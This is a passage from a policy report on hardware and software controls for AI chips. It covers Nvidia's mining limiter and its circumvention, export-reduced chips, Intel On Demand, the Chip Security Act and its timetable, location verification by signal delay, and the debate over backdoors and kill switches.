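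Nvidia's limiter used the driver, which is changeable software, to look for signs of Ethereum mining. Fixed circuits helped to authenticate the limiter through a secure handshake between the driver, the card's firmware and the silicon, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

About three weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit on some machines. The driver was genuine, so it passed the handshake. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. The company later shipped a revised card with a stronger limiter, but this did not affect the cards already sold.

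Outside programmers also weakened the limit over time. By August 2021 one mining program could restore about 70% of the full speed on newer limited cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. The limiter had lasted about 15 months against people using only software. A control on an AI accelerator would have to last much longer, because the chip stays useful for frontier development for several years.

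The comparison is somewhat unfair to licensing schemes that meter all use, since they do not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. But a similar mistaken driver release would be just as damaging to any control that relies on the chipmaker's signature.

### Chips cut down for export

Nvidia has also sold weaker versions of its AI chips to stay within US export rules. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly that rate. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

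Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. It did not publish how it lowered the speed, but chipmakers often make cheaper versions of a finished die by permanently disabling parts of it, for instance with fuses. The technical restriction appears to have held, as there seems to be no public report of anyone turning an A800 back into an A100.

The US government's test based on connection speed lasted about a year. In October 2023 the government began judging chips mainly on computing performance instead, which put the A800 and H800 under control. Chips already delivered to China kept their old limits, because nobody could tighten them remotely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and adapted its software to their slower connections.

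Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new rules. It cut the arithmetic heavily and left other parts fast:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | about 989 trillion | about 148 trillion |
| Data to and from memory per second | about 3.35 terabytes | about 4 terabytes |
| Data to nearby chips per second | 900 gigabytes | 900 gigabytes |

A buyer would need 989 ÷ 148 ≈ 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. But generating a chatbot's answers depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory was about 20% faster. In April 2025 the US government decided that the H20 also needed an export licence, then announced in July that it would grant licences.

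These chips are the closest commercial example of a permanent restriction on AI hardware. The restriction needs no key, meter or contact with a regulator, so an attacker has little to steal or forge. But it slows harmless work as much as dangerous work, and a customer can compensate by buying more chips.

### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand, introduced with the company's server processors in January 2023, restricts less, and its restrictions can be lifted after sale. Some processors leave the factory with circuits for tasks such as compression and encryption switched off. A customer who wants to use them buys a licence, and Intel issues a signed activation for that particular processor. The processor checks the activation using a key in its internal memory and switches the circuits on. Intel also designed a version that meters use and bills for it.

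The wiring is the same before and after activation, so a permanent circuit can support permissions that change. There is no well-known public case of someone unlocking the functions without paying. This is only modest evidence that the lock is strong, because Intel's customers are mostly businesses bound by contracts, and the locked functions are extras. The processor works without them, whereas a licence for AI computation would control the main thing the buyer had paid for.

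### The Chip Security Act

Chip smuggling prompted the legislation before Congress. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling restricted H100s in a Shenzhen market, and cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

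Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House with colleagues from both parties. A version Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would have required exported AI chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification".

Huizenga proposed a looser requirement in June 2026, when he submitted the Act as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the mechanism to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Commerce Secretary adds.

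The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It lists several ways to comply:

| Accepted mechanism | New circuit needed? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site | No | Inspectors and access to the building |
| Periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another approved entity that it can account for every chip | No | The operator's honesty and control of the site |
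| Location checks using a trusted server and secure software or firmware | No | The chip's identity key and its response time |
| Anything else that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method | The Secretary's judgement |

A company could therefore comply by sending people to count its chips. It could also use a hardware mechanism, but other provisions make it unlikely that the first rules would require one. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which would seem to exclude designs without a working prototype, such as Petrie's off-switch. The amendment also cannot be read as directing the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

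Under a similar clause, the Act could not be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause limits what the Act orders the department to do, which is weaker than a ban, though supporters often describe it as one. A lawyer could argue that a later Secretary might still require these mechanisms under other powers.

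Fixed hardware could be required later. Two years after enactment, and annually for three more years, the Commerce Department would assess whether the mechanisms needed strengthening, including against tampering. The Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of an assessment. Each assessment would have to estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism at scale. A regulator would need this estimate to judge any of the designs in the research literature, but none of them includes one.

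If the Act became law in its June form at the end of December 2026, the timetable would be roughly:

- late July 2027: the department reports on suitable mechanisms
- late September 2027: it publishes proposed rules
- end of 2027: the final rule and the basic requirement are due
- end of 2028: it completes the first assessment of stronger mechanisms
- end of 2030: its deadline for imposing stronger mechanisms after that first assessment

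The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Factories that only manufacture other companies' designs would also be exempt. The Secretary could waive the requirements, with notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such mechanisms were available.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

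The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42 to 0. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

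Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A July press report, reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), said senior senators planned to include the Act in a package of changes to the Senate's version of the bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. Beijing promptly denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

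On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and that Congress might release the defence package within days. As of 4 December the Act was therefore close to a vote but not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the June amendment.

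According to Faisal, the Act directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. If that is accurate, companies could comply without a fixed circuit.

### How far software can go

Location checks have attracted the most attention because they could work on chips already in use. Like the schemes governance researchers propose, they calculate the chip's maximum distance from the delay between a server's signal and the chip's signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the signal and reply together could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

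Locating a chip more precisely requires a nearby server. To show that a chip is within 80 kilometres (about 50 miles), the server must receive the chip's reply within about 0.53 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel the 160-kilometre round trip at 300 kilometres per millisecond. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and network equipment adds delay, so the server would have to be well within 80 kilometres of the chip.

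IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary.

The location checks would use the identity key that Nvidia already fuses into its data-centre chips, and would need no new permanent feature. This weakens the objection that the industry would need years to redesign its chips. Transformer cites two to three years for major changes to a chip's architecture, while IAPS estimates that location checks could be introduced in as little as six months.

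A location check does not stop a smuggled chip from working. The exporter might have to tell the Commerce Department that the chip had failed to confirm its location, or that it showed signs of tampering or falsified replies. Officials would then have to find the chip, and they could do little if it was in China. The check would mainly affect later shipments, because a company whose chips kept disappearing would have trouble buying more.

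### China's questions about the H20

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, including "backdoors" (hidden ways into a device). The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features in exported chips. According to Vietnam Star, Chinese officials warned Nvidia against such features and potential vulnerabilities.

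No public evidence showed that the H20 contained a backdoor. But Nvidia could not easily prove that it didn't, because the design was secret and no published method can thoroughly inspect a chip that dense. Even a proposal for tracking could therefore make customers suspicious of chips that had no tracking feature.

The suspicion also gives China an argument for buying its own companies' chips. Transformer notes the fear that a tracking mandate could drive foreign customers away from US technology, although it describes Chinese alternatives as still far behind in quality and scale. Something similar happened to Clipper, except that its customers already had good alternatives.

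### Nvidia's case against hard-coded controls

Nvidia answered within days with a statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its GPUs have any such features and arguing that they never should. Export Compliance Daily reported the company's position on 7 August 2025 in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*.

The company mainly argues that a switch that lets a government disable chips would also attract hackers and hostile states. It calls built-in switches single points of failure and says good security layers several safeguards so that no single weakness can shut a system down. It says its GPUs are used in machines such as hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, which a faulty or stolen switch could affect.

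Nvidia also objects that a hardwired kill switch is "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. When researchers discovered the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and industry worked together to remove the risk, and Nvidia argues that the law should not now require companies to create vulnerabilities.

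Some of these objections apply to Petrie's proposed embedded off-switch. Its thousands of blocks avoid a single point of failure on the chip, but the authoriser's private key could still become one. A mistake in the blocks would also be permanent. The objection that hospital scanners could shut down is weaker, because most proposals concern data-centre chips, and the June amendment excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres.

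Nvidia's argument about secrecy does not apply to these designs. The company objects to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent", but a regulator could publish the design of a licensing circuit and tell every buyer about it. The control would then not be a hidden backdoor, though buyers might still resent it.

The statement cites Clipper as proof that built-in access creates vulnerabilities for attackers to exploit. But the weakness Blaze found let users evade government eavesdropping rather than letting strangers listen to them. Evasion by the user is the most important failure for a usage control, so Clipper is a better warning for regulators than for chip owners.

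### How supporters of the Act replied

In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, shares Nvidia's opposition to backdoors, kill switches and spyware but argues that a location check is none of these. It says the check would use existing chip-management channels, could not change a chip's performance, and would not reveal what the chip was computing. It also quotes Nvidia's statement that optional software features under the user's control "are not hardware backdoors".

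The group says location checks differ from Clipper in three ways. They can arrive in a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. They do not read anyone's data. Companies would run them as a public process, whereas Clipper used a secret government cipher. These differences are real, but they support location checks in software, not a permanent licensing circuit, which needs new hardware and gives an outsider power over the chip.

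Supporters are less convincing when they say that location data would stay with companies unless there was evidence of diversion or tampering. The June amendment would let the Commerce Department verify a chip's ownership and location itself, and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. That may be reasonable for export enforcement, but it would give the government more information than supporters suggest.

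In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full technical review before it imposed what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted companies to test the technology at global scale first, and pointed out that many data centres have no outside network connection. The Action Fund replied that nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying it, and that isolated data centres could use audits or signed statements instead. However, by June 2026 a group of businesses that track international shipments of sensitive technology had endorsed the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026).

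### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has meanwhile built much of what the Act's supporters wanted. In 2025 it introduced a software tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia's blog that year described its fleet software as "opt-in". The tool uses data from servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

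On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records support audits by the Commerce Department. Bloomberg described the company's wider compliance overhaul as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls.

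The change came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks of this kind can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. The Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show that a chip is still in the right building. Voltgrid News also reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

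Coverage is a bigger problem. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, more than the roughly 100,000 that Nvidia gives as the tool's minimum coverage. The requirement also applies to companies that Nvidia deals with and can refuse to supply. A smuggler who bought chips through a shell company would have no reason to run the software, and Nvidia would notice only if it expected those chips to report.

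### Heim's caution

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has cautioned that software or firmware may serve the same purposes as hardware controls. Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act support his point, since both are meant to locate chips and neither requires a circuit that cannot change.

His caution applies less well to purposes that Congress has so far avoided. The Act deals only with location, one of the four functions that governance researchers most often propose. It does not require chips to verify what work they have done, limit the size of a cluster or stop when a licence expires. Software may be enough to check on a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler with no such relationship can ignore it, and under the June amendment the chip would keep working.
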